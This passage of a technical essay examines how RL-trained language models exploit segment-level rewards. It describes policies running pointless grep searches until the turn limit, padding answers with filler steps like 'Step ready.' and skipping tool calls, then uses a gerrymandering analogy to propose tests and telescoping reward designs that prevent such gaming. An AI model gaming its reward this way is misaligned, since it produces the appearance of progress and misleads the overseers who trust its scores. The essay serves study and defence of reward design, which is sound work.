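When a model calls a tool, the software inserts the tool's reply into the text before the model continues. *SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these insertions as boundaries. A mask marks each token with 1 if the policy wrote it and 0 if it came from outside. The last unbroken run of 1s is the summary, or final reply to the user, and all earlier runs of 1s together form the tool segment. Each segment gets its own reward, which the software compares only with the same kind of reward in the other answers to that prompt.

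This separation keeps a bad tool call from earning reward for a good summary. In one example, a user asks where an order is. The model looks up the order's history instead of its current status but still answers correctly, so ordinary GRPO could reinforce the wrong call. With separate rewards, a 7B model's success rate on the main test rose from 76.6% to 79.1%. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, it rose from 31.9% to 41.0%.

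The policy can't create a boundary by writing a tag, as it could under ScalePRM, because the mask records where each token came from. But if the policy never calls a tool, the mask has only one run of 1s, so the whole answer counts as summary and no token receives a tool score, however badly the task needed a tool. Suppose a fluent guess gets a summary score of 0.75 in a group that averages 0.5. Training then reinforces every token in the guess, including those where the policy started to answer instead of making a call.

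Zhan, Liu and colleagues anticipated this. If a task requires a tool and the answer contains no call, the reward is −0.5 regardless of the summary. By the end of training, only 0.4% of answers omitted a call. When the researchers removed both this penalty and the summary score's training signal, the rate was 14.2%.

The 14.2% is weak evidence that policies learn to avoid tools. In a representative run of the full method, the rate was already 10–15% at the start, so the policy trained without these signals may have stayed near its starting rate. It also had no summary reward to gain by skipping the call. A run that kept the summary reward and removed only the penalty would test the incentive directly, but the paper doesn't report one.

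Extra calls usually lower the tool score. If a task needs two calls and the policy makes those two plus two others, the part of the score for choosing the right tools falls from 1 to 0.67.

### Adding turns and avoiding them

The clearest report of a policy adding turns is *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* by Sun, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to fix software bugs in at most 15 turns. Each turn earned 0.1 for correct format, 0.1 for a command that ran, and usually 0.2 for the choice of tool. The final result earned −2 if the policy never submitted anything, 0 if its fix failed the tests, and 10 if the fix passed.

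A pointless search therefore earned 0.4. Fifteen such searches earned 6, or 4 after the penalty for not submitting, whereas submitting a failed fix on the fifth turn earned 2. A working fix would have earned far more, but the model solved 0.2% of the test problems before this training. It learned to run the search command "grep" repeatedly until it reached the turn limit. The total reward rose while the share of test problems on which it submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4%.

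This is strong evidence for that reward. The results are averages over three random seeds, the reward for final results fell as the total rose, and the formula predicts the behavior. It resembles step inflation, because each turn deserved its score under the rules and the gain came from the number of turns. (A reward for the change in expected success at each turn would give a useless search nothing.)

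To fix this, the researchers withheld the turn rewards unless the policy submitted a change to the code. The submission rate rose to 93.8% by step 75, then fell to 80.6% by step 100, but the share of problems solved stayed at 0.2%. The policy could still have earned 0.4 for each useless turn before submitting, and the researchers don't report whether it used more turns.

*ASTRA* (2026) used tasks with a known number of sub-tasks and found that the number of turns rose under one reward and fell under another. When the reward was the share of sub-tasks solved, extra tool calls carried no penalty, and the number of turns grew until training collapsed. When the reward was the number of sub-tasks solved divided by the number of tool calls, turns dropped sharply and training collapsed later. Combining the two rewards kept training stable. As with ScalePRM's step counts, the opposite changes are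 good evidence that the rewards caused them, although some of the extra turns may have been real attempts to solve more sub-tasks.

Zhan, Liu and colleagues provide weaker evidence from a run with ToolPO, an older method that adds a reward for correct calls. An 8B model went from 1.71 to 3.98 calls per task, when about two were needed, and its success rate declined. In their version, the added reward is the number of correct calls divided by the number of calls in the reference solution, so unnecessary calls don't lower it. But this was a single run, and the reward for the final result came from a language model that might have been easy to fool.

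Policies also learn to stop early. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent navigates screens by clicking and then declares the task complete. Most of the reward depended on the final turn, and the agent could choose which turn was final. In one run, its outputs became much shorter as the reward rose quickly, and it never learned the necessary clicks. Giving the agent fewer types of actions reduced the problem.

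An agent can stop using tools even when individual turns aren't rewarded. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that an image-reasoning agent trained with standard GRPO gradually stopped using its tool while accuracy rose, and the same happened on a larger dataset. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a small model increasingly answered without tools as its training accuracy improved. Neither case shows gaming, since the policies were getting more answers right. A fall in the number of turns is therefore not enough to establish that a policy is avoiding a turn-level score.

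Some designers set limits in advance. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives a reward of 0.1 per tool-call turn, capped at 1, to discourage meaningless repetition. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) subtracts 0.1 if the first turn contains no tool call. Such a rule can ensure that a call happens, but not that it is useful. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes agents that make valid calls and then give answers that don't depend on what the tools returned.

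In these cases, the policy couldn't place boundaries directly because the boundary rule was outside its control, but it could still change the units through what it wrote and the calls it made. Rescoring early and late answers under one fixed boundary rule can expose a policy that moves its own step markers, but it would miss these changes because the rule was fixed throughout training. A better check is to compare the reward with a measure that extra claims or turns can't change, such as coverage of a prepared list of facts or the share of bugs fixed.

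## Electoral districts: measuring whether lines were drawn for advantage

Gerrymandering means drawing electoral districts so that a party wins more seats from the same votes. It is a deliberate zoning effect, and in the United States it has led to decades of lawsuits about how to tell a rigged map from one that favors a party by chance. Statisticians have proposed several measures for these cases. Most are easy to game, but one test, which compares the real map with thousands of alternatives, could be adapted to credit boundaries in model output.

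### Packing, cracking and wasted votes

A mapmaker can pack the other party's supporters into a few districts, which that party wins by far more votes than it needs. The mapmaker can also crack those supporters, spreading them over several districts so that they fall short of a majority in each.

Suppose 50 voters must be divided into five districts of ten. Twenty back party A and thirty back party B. If A draws the lines, it can put 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1 of its supporters in the five districts. This cracks twelve of B's supporters across three districts and packs the other eighteen into two. A wins three of the five seats with 40% of the vote.

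Stephanopoulos and McGhee (2015) proposed the efficiency gap to measure whether district lines were drawn for advantage. Under this measure, a vote is wasted if it goes to a losing candidate, or to a winner who already has half the votes in the district.

| District | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's wasted votes | B's wasted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 and 5 (each) | 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
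| Total | 20 | 30 | 5 | 20 |

The efficiency gap is the difference in wasted votes divided by all votes:

$$\frac{W_B - W_A}{N} = \frac{20-5}{50} = 30\%$$

in A's favor. Half the votes in every district are wasted, so the gap always lies between −50% and 50%, as *Don't Trust A Single Gerrymandering Metric* (2024) points out. If all districts have the same turnout, there is a shortcut that needs only the totals. Take A's share of seats minus 50%, then subtract twice its share of votes minus 50%. Here that is 10% + 20%, which again gives 30%.

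The mean-median difference is simpler. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a party's median district vote share minus its mean share. A's shares are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, with a median of 0.6 and a mean of 0.4, so the difference is 0.2. A positive difference is supposed to mean that the map helps A.

### Large gaps without a gerrymander

Now suppose A's supporters live evenly across the state, so that each district has four of them. A wins nothing and wastes all 20 of its votes, while B wastes 5. The gap is 30% again, this time in B's favor, but nobody had to draw a line for B's benefit, because every map gives this result if every neighborhood has the same mix of voters.

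In Massachusetts, for example, Republicans get about 35% of the statewide vote but are spread so evenly that ordinary maps elect only Democrats to Congress. DeFord and colleagues cite a study that found several recent elections in which no map built from whole precincts could have produced even one Republican district. Justice Kennedy made the general point in a 2006 Supreme Court case, writing that "asymmetry alone is not a reliable measure of unconstitutional partisanship."

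An efficiency gap of zero generally gives the larger party a bonus in seats, as *Representation in District-Based Elections* (2026) notes, so it isn't the same as proportional representation. If A won two of the five seats with its 40% of the vote, a proportional result, the gap would be 10% in its favor. The measure also jumps when a close seat changes hands, a weakness that *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (2020) discusses. In a five-seat state with large districts, a few voters changing sides could move it by about 20 points.

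The mean-median difference is 0 for the even spread, although A wins no seats. It can also indicate bias towards the wrong party. In Utah, which has four congressional districts, Republicans won 71.55% of the two-party vote for the Senate in 2016. DeFord and colleagues generated 100,000 maps of the state, of which 5,734 gave Democrats a seat. By the mean-median difference, all 5,734 were biased towards Republicans, even though Democrats could not realistically win more than one seat.

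Republican shares of 45%, 78%, 80% and 83.2% average 71.55%, but their median is 79%. The district that Democrats win lowers the mean but doesn't change the median. A law that required the difference between the two to be near zero would have guaranteed Republicans all four seats. In North Carolina, some maps that gave Republicans 11 of 13 seats had nearly perfect scores. A mapmaker who knows the formula can therefore draw a map that scores well and still favors their party.

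### Compactness

Many people judge a map by its shapes. The original gerrymander got its name in 1812 because a Massachusetts district looked like a salamander. The Polsby-Popper score puts a number on this. For a district with area $a$ and perimeter $p$, it is

$$\frac{4\pi a}{p^2}.$$

A circle scores 1, a square 0.79, and a strip ten times as long as it is wide 0.26.

A district's shape is weak evidence of whether it was drawn for advantage. A district that follows a coastline has a long perimeter and a low compactness score, even if its purpose is innocent. And a mapmaker with a computer can usually find compact districts that give the same advantage as contorted ones. *Free Elections in the Free State* (2025) describes how a court struck down a contorted congressional map in North Carolina, and the state replaced it with one that had much better shapes but similar partisan properties.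 The replacement became the subject of *Rucho v. Common Cause*.

Text has no real equivalent of compactness, since every unit is a continuous stretch of tokens. The nearest thing is a limit on length.

### Comparing a map with thousands of others

The measures so far compare a map with an ideal, such as equal numbers of wasted votes. An ensemble test compares it with other maps that the state could have drawn:

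1. A computer generates thousands of maps at random that meet the state's legal criteria, such as equal population and connected districts, but ignore party.
2. It counts the votes from a real past election under each map and records how many seats each party would have won.
3. The analyst lines up the results and finds where the real map falls.

If party B's voters live close together in cities, that is true in every map, so the comparison accounts for geography. In the example with evenly spread voters, every random map would also give A no seats, so the real map would look ordinary despite its 30% gap. According to *Adversarial Configurations for the ReCom Transition Function* (2026), experts have converged on this approach. The leading way to generate the maps is ReCom, which repeatedly merges neighboring districts and divides them again.

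North Carolina's 2016 map shows how strong the evidence can be. Republican legislators told their mapmaker to produce ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones, and one of the committee's chairmen said openly that the aim was to elect Republicans. They won ten of the 13 seats that year with a bare majority of the statewide vote. In *Rucho*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2019, the challengers presented two ensembles:

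| Ensemble | Maps | At least one more Democrat than the real map | Larger differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's own criteria, without party | 3,000 | 100% | 77% elected three or four more |
| More general criteria | 24,518 | Over 99% | Over 70% elected two or three more |

*Quantifying Gerrymandering in North Carolina* (Herschlag, Kang and colleagues, 2018) describes what appears to be the larger ensemble. It also tests a map drawn by a bipartisan panel of retired judges. The judges' map produced a split of seats that appeared in 39% of the random maps with the 2012 votes and 28% with the 2016 votes, the second most common result both times. The splits under the state's 2012 and 2016 maps each appeared in less than 1%.

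The researchers also used the ensemble to see how the legislature's maps worked. They sorted each map's 13 districts from least to most Democratic. In a typical random map, the Democratic vote share rose gradually from one district to the next, but in both of the legislature's maps it jumped between the tenth and eleventh. The three most Democratic districts had more Democrats than expected, and several in the middle had fewer, as packing and cracking would produce.

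The researchers also made small changes to each map, producing about 2,500 nearby versions. They scored each version by how far its districts' vote shares were from those in the ensemble. The changes made the state's two maps noticeably more typical but hardly affected the judges' map. This suggests somebody had tuned the state's boundaries precisely, since an arbitrary map should be no more extreme than its neighbors.

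### Objections and replies

The Supreme Court rejected the challenge 5 to 4. Writing for the majority, Chief Justice Roberts objected that the baseline depends on each state's criteria, which the gerrymanderers may have chosen. Different criteria would shift the typical map, so the same districts could pass or fail depending on what the legislature said it wanted. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that this dependence was an advantage, because using the state's own criteria keeps judges from imposing their own ideas of fairness.

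Roberts was right that a legislature could adopt neutral-sounding criteria that happen to help it, and the test would miss this. But that matters little in North Carolina, where two different sets of criteria gave essentially the same answer. Herschlag and colleagues concede that there is no single correct way to weight the possible maps, but their results barely changed under other weightings. *Parameter Effects in ReCom Ensembles* (2025) compared 315 ensembles from seven states and found that how strictly the computer equalized populations made almost no difference, though it warns that modelling choices may introduce subtle biases.

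The majority also asked how far from the typical map is too far. Kagan answered that a map worse than all 3,000 alternatives is too far by any standard. If the real map had come from the same random process as the alternatives, it would have had at most a 1 in 3,001 chance of being the single most extreme.

That calculation assumes that the random maps are a fair sample, which is hard to guarantee when the computer makes each map by altering the last one. *Assessing significance in a Markov chain without mixing* (2016) avoids this assumption with a test that starts at the real map and takes a random walk through neighboring maps. If the real map is among the most extreme fraction $\varepsilon$ of the maps on the walk, the significance level is $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, as stated in *Empirical Power Analysis of a Statistical Test to Quantify Gerrymandering* (2025). A map in the most extreme 1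 in 20,000 is therefore significant at the 1% level. This is much more cautious than reading the rank as a probability, but it holds for a walk of any length. *Separating effect from significance in Markov chain tests* (2019) develops a version that separates how extreme a map is from how strong the evidence is.

Roberts's remaining doubt was about predicting elections. After the Court rejected a challenge to a Pennsylvania map that seemed to favor Republicans, Democrats went from 7 of the state's 19 seats to 11 within a few years. Kagan answered that the lower courts had relied on the same kind of data that mapmakers use to plan their advantage. Roberts's doubt does not apply to model output, because the grader can score the same text again without anyone guessing how voters will behave.

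### What courts do with this evidence now

*Rucho* barred federal courts from hearing claims of partisan gerrymandering, whatever the statistics show, but state courts can still hear them under state law. Later in 2019 a North Carolina court struck down the state's legislative maps under the state constitution, as *Compactness statistics for spanning tree recombination* (2021) recounts. In September 2026 Wisconsin's highest court heard two challenges to that state's congressional map (Rice, 2026, *Wisconsin Supreme Court hears challenges to pro-GOP congressional gerrymander*). The use of ensembles varies, and *Free Elections in the Free State* notes that a recent challenge to New Hampshire's districts didn't include one.

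Challenges based on race have also become harder. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, in April 2026, the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to strike down a map with a second majority-Black district. JURIST's *Divided Supreme Court affirms Louisiana gerrymander ruling* (2026) reports that the decision sets a higher standard for showing that a map discriminates by race. NewsBusters' *Supreme Court Upholds Decision Ending Louisiana's Race-Based Gerrymandering* quotes the opinion's statement that the Voting Rights Act leaves states free to draw districts for partisan advantage. A state could now even use evidence that its map is extremely partisan to argue that party rather than race explains its lines.

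### A proposal: redrawing the boundaries in model output

The ensemble test could be adapted to language models as a redrawing test. This is a proposal, and the numbers below are invented. An experimenter would take answers from several checkpoints (versions of the policy saved at different points in training) and keep the text and the grader fixed. For each answer, software would draw many alternative sets of boundaries with the same number of units and the same length limits, and the grader would score them all. The result would be the percentile of the policy's actual boundaries among the alternatives, ranked by score.

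Suppose an answer has eight operations, with mistakes in the fourth and sixth, and the policy has divided it into three units. The scoring is the same as in the earlier six-operation table, with the mean as the reward. If each unit must have at least two operations, there are six possible divisions:

| Operations in each unit | Units with a mistake | Reward | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 83 |
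| 3, 3, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 83 |
| 2, 2, 4 | 2 | 1/3 | 33 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 33 |
| 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 33 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 33 |

An answer's percentile is the share of random divisions that score lower than its own division, plus half the share that score the same. The favorable divisions put both mistakes in one unit. A single answer at the 83rd percentile isn't evidence of gaming, because a third of random divisions score equally well. The evidence comes from the average percentile over many answers and from how that average changes.

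Suppose every answer early in training has these two mistakes and the policy picks one of the six divisions at random. The next table compares that checkpoint with two possible later ones. In one, the policy makes the same mistakes but picks a favorable division 80% of the time. In the other, it still divides at random but gets 28% of its answers entirely right.

| Checkpoint | Reward with its own cuts | Average reward with redrawn cuts | Average percentile | Correct answers |
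|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.44 | 0.44 | 50 | 0% |
| Later, better cuts | 0.60 | 0.44 | 73 | 0% |
| Later, better work | 0.60 | 0.60 | 50 | 28% |

Both later policies would look the same on a chart of the reward. A policy that games its reward should match the middle row, where the percentile rises but accuracy does not. The difference between the two reward columns also shows how much reward the cuts add. The percentile can't show this, because a policy could reach a very high percentile with cuts that add almost nothing to its reward.

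If percentile and accuracy rise together, the result is ambiguous. The policy may have learned to put boundaries where steps really end, which can help the grader find mistakes or, in a system like b1, help the policy write. Or it may be gaming the boundaries while improving for other reasons.

Redrawing segment boundaries in text is easier than redrawing districts. A 200-token answer can be divided into six segments of at least ten tokens in about 498 million ways, but software can choose among them at random with equal probability. Each draw is independent of the last, which avoids the problem with random walks. Most of the work is grading. Using 20 alternatives for each of 1,000 answers adds 20,000 gradings per checkpoint. That should be enough, because the averages matter more than any one answer's exact rank.

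Keeping the number of units the same hides any gain from changing that number. If a policy puts its whole answer in one unit, as PURE's did, there is only one possible division and the percentile stays at 50. The test could miss ScalePRM's step inflation for the same reason. An experimenter should therefore run the test twice, once with each answer's actual number of units and once with the number that the policy typically used before training. The first run measures only the gain from where the cuts fall, and the second also includes any gain from adding or removing cuts.

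### Which alternative cuts are neutral?

The result depends on the alternatives, and Roberts's objection about the baseline is stronger here than it was in North Carolina. If the software cuts at random tokens, many cuts will split a sentence or a formula, and the grader may give the pieces lower scores for that reason alone, as PRPO's grader may have done with random cuts. Even an untrained policy would then rank near the top, so the percentile could not rise much.

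Allowing cuts only at the ends of sentences avoids most of this, but the policy writes the sentences, much like a legislature that writes its own districting criteria. The policy could learn to put both mistakes from the example into one long sentence, so that no permitted cut separates them. Every division would then score 2/3, and the percentile would stay at 50. The reward with redrawn cuts would also rise, as if the work had improved, and only the unchanged accuracy would suggest otherwise.

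Comparing each checkpoint with the policy before training helps, because a grader that scores awkward cuts lower will do so at both points. But if the policy's sentences get longer during training, random cuts will split more of them, and the percentile will rise without any gaming. To check for this, the experimenter could train a second copy of the policy as a control, rewarding only final answers, then divide its answers by the same boundary rule and run the same test. Any rise in the control can't come from a reward for favorable cuts, because its reward doesn't depend on where the cuts fall.

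Another set of alternatives, modeled on the nearby maps in North Carolina, would have the software move one boundary at a time to the previous or next sentence end. These divisions differ little from the actual one, so it is harder to argue that they are unreasonable. But a boundary at the true end of a step may also score better than its neighbors, so telling gaming from good placement would still require the accuracy figures. The strongest evidence of gaming would be a percentile that rises under several sets of alternatives but not in the control, while accuracy stays flat.

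## Rewards that stay the same wherever the boundaries fall

A redrawing test can detect boundary gaming after training. A designer can also try to prevent it by choosing a reward whose total doesn't depend on where the boundaries fall. Among rewards that add up unit scores, only one kind of formula has this property, and several published methods use it or come close. With such a formula, the policy gains nothing by moving a boundary, but the boundaries can still change which tokens get the credit, and the policy can still exploit the grader's errors.

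### The only sums that ignore the cuts

Number the positions in an answer from 0 at the start to $T$ at the end. A unit that runs from position $i$ to position $j$ gets a score $g(i,j)$, which may depend on the text but not on where the other cuts fall. The sum of the unit scores is the same for every division exactly when each position has a number $\Phi$ such that

$$g(i,j)=\Phi(j)-\Phi(i).$$

If the scores have this form and the cuts fall at $t_1,\dots,t_{K-1}$, the sum is

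$$[\Phi(t_1)-\Phi(0)]+[\Phi(t_2)-\Phi(t_1)]+\dots+[\Phi(T)-\Phi(t_{K-1})]=\Phi(T)-\Phi(0).$$

This is a telescoping sum, which means every value in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels.

To prove the converse, suppose the total is $C$ however anyone divides the answer. Set $\Phi(0)=0$ and $\Phi(j)=g(0,j)$, and compare three divisions:

- With no cuts, $\Phi(T)=C$.
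- With one cut at $j$, $\Phi(j)+g(j,T)=C$, so $g(j,T)=C-\Phi(j)$.
- With cuts at $i$ and $j$, $\Phi(i)+g(i,j)+g(j,T)=C$.

Putting the value of $g(j,T)$ into the last equation gives $g(i,j)=\Phi(j)-\Phi(i)$, which completes the proof.

$\Phi$ doesn't have to measure quality. On the street with 120 unemployed workers, $\Phi$ could be the number of unemployed people between the start of the street and a given point, which is why redrawing the areas never changed the total. A reward of one point per correct unit doesn't meet the condition, because two correct operations earn 2 points as separate units but only 1 point when combined into one unit.

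The condition also requires that $\Phi$ at a given position stay the same when earlier cuts move. A PRM whose input text includes step tags may violate this requirement, since moving a tag changes the input.

### Four values and four ways to cut

Suppose a grader estimates the chance of a correct final answer as 0.5 at the start, 0.6 after the first step, 0.9 after the second and 0.7 at the end. The table lists the four ways to divide the answer at these points and shows how three common changes to the formula affect the total.

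| Cuts | Changes in $\Phi$ | Sum | Mean | Discount of 0.9 per unit | Rises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| After the first step | +0.1, +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| After the second step | +0.4, −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| After both | +0.1, +0.3, −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.4 |

Taking the mean divides a fixed total by the number of units, so it favors a single unit when the total is positive, as it is here, and many units when the total is negative.

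Rewarding only the rises in $\Phi$ gives the policy more reward when boundaries separate a rise from a fall. Because drops in $\Phi$ aren't penalized, the policy could earn more by letting $\Phi$ fall and recover several times.

Discounting shrinks later rewards by a factor $\gamma$. In the table, each unit earns $0.9\,\Phi(\text{end})-\Phi(\text{start})$, and this reward is multiplied by another 0.9 for every unit before it. The total for $K$ units is $0.9^K\times 0.7-0.5$, which falls with every extra cut. Discounting by token instead of by unit solves this, because the unit from $i$ to $j$ then contributes $\gamma^j\Phi(j)-\gamma^i\Phi(i)$ and the sum again telescopes.

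*SHAPE* (2026) uses a discount that depends on the length of each segment to discourage long-winded reasoning. A segment's reward is its change in $\Phi$ minus what the paper calls a tax, which is larger for longer segments and for higher $\Phi$. The paper proves that correct answers still earn more than incorrect ones, but the total reward depends on where the segments are cut. If the tax were 0.1% of the final $\Phi$ per token, the tax on a 100-token segment ending at 0.8 would be 0.08. Cutting the segment in half at a point where $\Phi$ is 0.4 would reduce the total tax to 0.06.

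Training software can also break the condition. If it subtracts an average $\mu$ from every unit's score, as DeepSeekMath's process version of GRPO does, the total becomes $0.2-K\mu$, which again depends on the number of units.

### When a minimum ignores the cuts

When a reward is based on the lowest unit score, that score stays the same however any stretch of text is divided if and only if each unit's score equals the lowest score among its parts. The exact scores in the six-operation table met this condition.

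A reward based on the minimum score still depends on where the boundaries fall if the grader is lenient on long units. If the grader gives a long unit roughly the average of its parts' scores, merging steps that would score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 raises the minimum from 0.1 to about 0.6.

A PRM that scores everything written so far, such as the one behind PURE's minimum-based credit, also misses a low point unless a cut falls there. With the values above, the lowest score after the start is 0.6 with a cut after the first step and 0.7 without one.

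### Potential-based shaping

The telescoping formula has been part of reinforcement learning since the 1990s. Shaping means adding rewards that guide a learner towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. Careless shaping can backfire. For example, an agent that earns a point for each step towards a goal and loses nothing for stepping away can collect points forever by walking in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to rewards that didn't have the form

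$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after an action and $\Phi$ is a function called the potential. They proved that adding $F$ leaves the best policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

When $\gamma=1$, $F$ is the telescoping unit score. The proof above compares different divisions of one answer, while the 1999 theorem compares different policies, which can produce different answers. Suppose two wrong answers to the same problem start at $\Phi=0.5$, and one ends at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. Their totals are 0.2 and 0.4 wherever the cuts fall, so training favors the second although both are wrong. To avoid this, the designer has to set $\Phi$ to zero at the end of every answer, as *Agentic In-Context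 Learning* (2026) and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) state. Both answers then have a shaping total of −0.5, and only the outcome reward can distinguish them.

Some designers deliberately keep the final potential as partial credit. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) measures how well an unfinished answer matches a reference solution and rewards each segment for the improvement. It cuts at turns or into equal chunks, and the total reward is the same either way. *Tev* (2026) keeps partial credit in agent tasks, with $\Phi=1$ exactly when the final check passes, so any success outscores any failure. These rewards meet the condition on cuts but not the stronger condition on policies.

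The potential often changes during training, and papers disagree on whether the guarantee still holds. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* says it does, relying on a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko. *Length Value Model* (2026) says it no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. The theorem covers potentials that change with time, but doesn't by itself cover rewards recomputed later or potentials that depend on the learner's hidden state. For the cuts within one answer, using the same version of $\Phi$ at every position is enough.

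### Turning PRM scores into bounded rewards

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, were early to limit what a policy could gain from extra steps. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on a reward for correct answers plus the sum of the PRM scores for each step. The policy learned to append steps such as "Step ready." and "Step nothing.", which scored only 0.12 and 0.13 but still added to the sum. One answer earned a return of 146.42, while a correct final answer was worth 5 in the main experiments.

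They tried two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces anything positive with zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0).$$

Under Clip, extra steps can only lower the total reward or leave it unchanged. The total still depends on where the boundaries fall, because merging two low-scoring steps can turn two penalties into one.

Delta gives each step its own PRM score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing. For an answer with at least two steps, the sum is

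$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\dots+r_{K-1}=r_1.$$

This telescopes to the score of the first step, so the total still depends on where the first cut falls. With PRM scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 at the three later points in the example, Delta's total is 0.6 if the first cut comes after the first step and 0.9 if it comes after the second. With no cuts, it is 0. A policy could gain a little by ending its first step where the PRM score is highest, but never more than 1.

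| Reward added to correctness | Total for an answer | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.6% |
| PRM scores | Can grow with every step | 11.2% |
| Clip | Zero or negative | 30.3% |
| Delta | First step's score | 30.7% |
| Clip, then Delta | First step's clipped score | 31.4% |

The untrained model scored 24.9%. The figure for plain PRM scores comes from the first pass through the training data, because accuracy fell afterwards. Both remedies prevented the collapse, but it is less clear that they made the PRM useful, since Delta beat training on correctness alone by only 0.1 points. The combination improved accuracy with randomly sampled answers for all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. When the models always chose the most likely token, it improved accuracy for five of them by 0.2 to 0.9 points and reduced it for the other by 0.4.

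*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler way to keep the total constant. Its version of Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) subtracts the answer's average PRM score from each step's score, so the results always add up to zero. This doesn't contradict the proof above, because each step's reward depends on all the other steps as well as on its own start and end.

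They compared the rewards on about 84,000 existing answers from the VersaPRM dataset, which labels each line of reasoning +1 or −1. When the original labels were added to the outcome reward, 45% of all answers were correct but scored below the best answer to the same question. Delta reduced this to 0.6%, but 13.5% of all answers were wrong and still had the top score. GRM had no errors of either kind.

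GRM's perfect result was guaranteed, because only correctness can affect the ranking when every shaping total is zero. Delta's errors probably depend partly on the weights. Forbes and colleagues appear to value a correct answer at 1, the same as one good line, so a wrong answer with a good first line can outscore a correct answer with a bad first line. Gao, Xu and colleagues used weights that give every correct answer at least 5 and every wrong one at most 1. The comparison didn't involve training a policy, so it can't show whether GRM improves learning.

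The same abstract proposes ADOPS, which makes the smallest correction needed to keep correct answers ahead of wrong ones. It also had no errors, but its totals can still depend on where the cuts fall because it leaves many of the original PRM rewards in place.

### Chances of success as the potential

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, base their reward on probability. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), trains a model to predict $h(t)$, the chance that step $t$ is the first to put the answer beyond rescue. The chance that the reasoning is still sound after step $t$ is

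$$S(t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1-h(k)\big).$$

With $\Phi(t)=\log S(t)$, the reward for each step is $\log(1-h(t))$ and the total is $\log S(T)$. If the probabilities were exact, moving the boundaries wouldn't change the total. For example, two steps with a 10% risk each leave a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of success. Merged into one step, they should have a 19% risk, and the reward would be $\log 0.81\approx-0.21$, the same as the sum of the two separate rewards.

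A learned model might not be this consistent. If it predicts a 15% risk for the merged step, merging raises the reward to −0.16. An extra step can never raise the total, as with Lightman and colleagues' product of step scores, so CRM should prevent step inflation but might encourage merging.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues cite the theorem on potential-based shaping in support of the reward. But the runs that use only CRM have no separate outcome reward for the theorem to preserve. The final potential also isn't zero, so the total reward is the model's estimate that the answer is correct.

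The results were still good. After training on 57,000 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.5% accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks with CRM alone, 43.7% with verified answers alone and 36.9% with an ordinary PRM. Almost half of CRM's lead over verified answers comes from the 2024 AIME, where the model solved 13 of the 30 problems with CRM and nine with verified answers. With the ordinary PRM, the reward rose while the answers became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. CRM avoided this. The published curves for these runs track reward, answer length, repetition and accuracy, but not step counts, which would show whether the policy learned to merge steps.

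Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), the method of Guo and colleagues, uses a Monte Carlo estimate $\hat V$ of the policy's value at each cut, based on nine continuations. A segment's advantage is

$$\hat V(\text{end})-\hat V(\text{start}).$$

When the last value is the actual result, the advantages add up to that result minus the estimate at the prompt. This meets the condition exactly, even with noisy estimates, because the segments on either side of a cut use the same estimate, so its error cancels in the total. Each segment's advantage is still noisy. If a segment makes no difference and the true chance is 0.5 at both ends, its estimated advantage has a standard deviation of about 0.24.

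SPO also has a version that uses less compute, in which the sampled answers form a tree. Each branch's advantage is its value minus the average value of the branches that share its parent. That average is the parent's estimated value, so the sum of advantages along an answer still telescopes. An optional variant divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the values in its group, which breaks the cancellation because the divisor differs between groups.

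### A bonus only for segments that help

PROVER still uses the value difference, but only when it is positive. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) develops it for agents that act over many turns. If one to three of the eight attempts at a task succeed, a separate language model compares the shortest success with the failures and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may explain the difference. The policy then continues eight times from just before the segment and eight times from just after it. If its success rate is higher from after the segment than from before it, the tokens in the segment get the increase as a bonus on top of their GRPO advantage.

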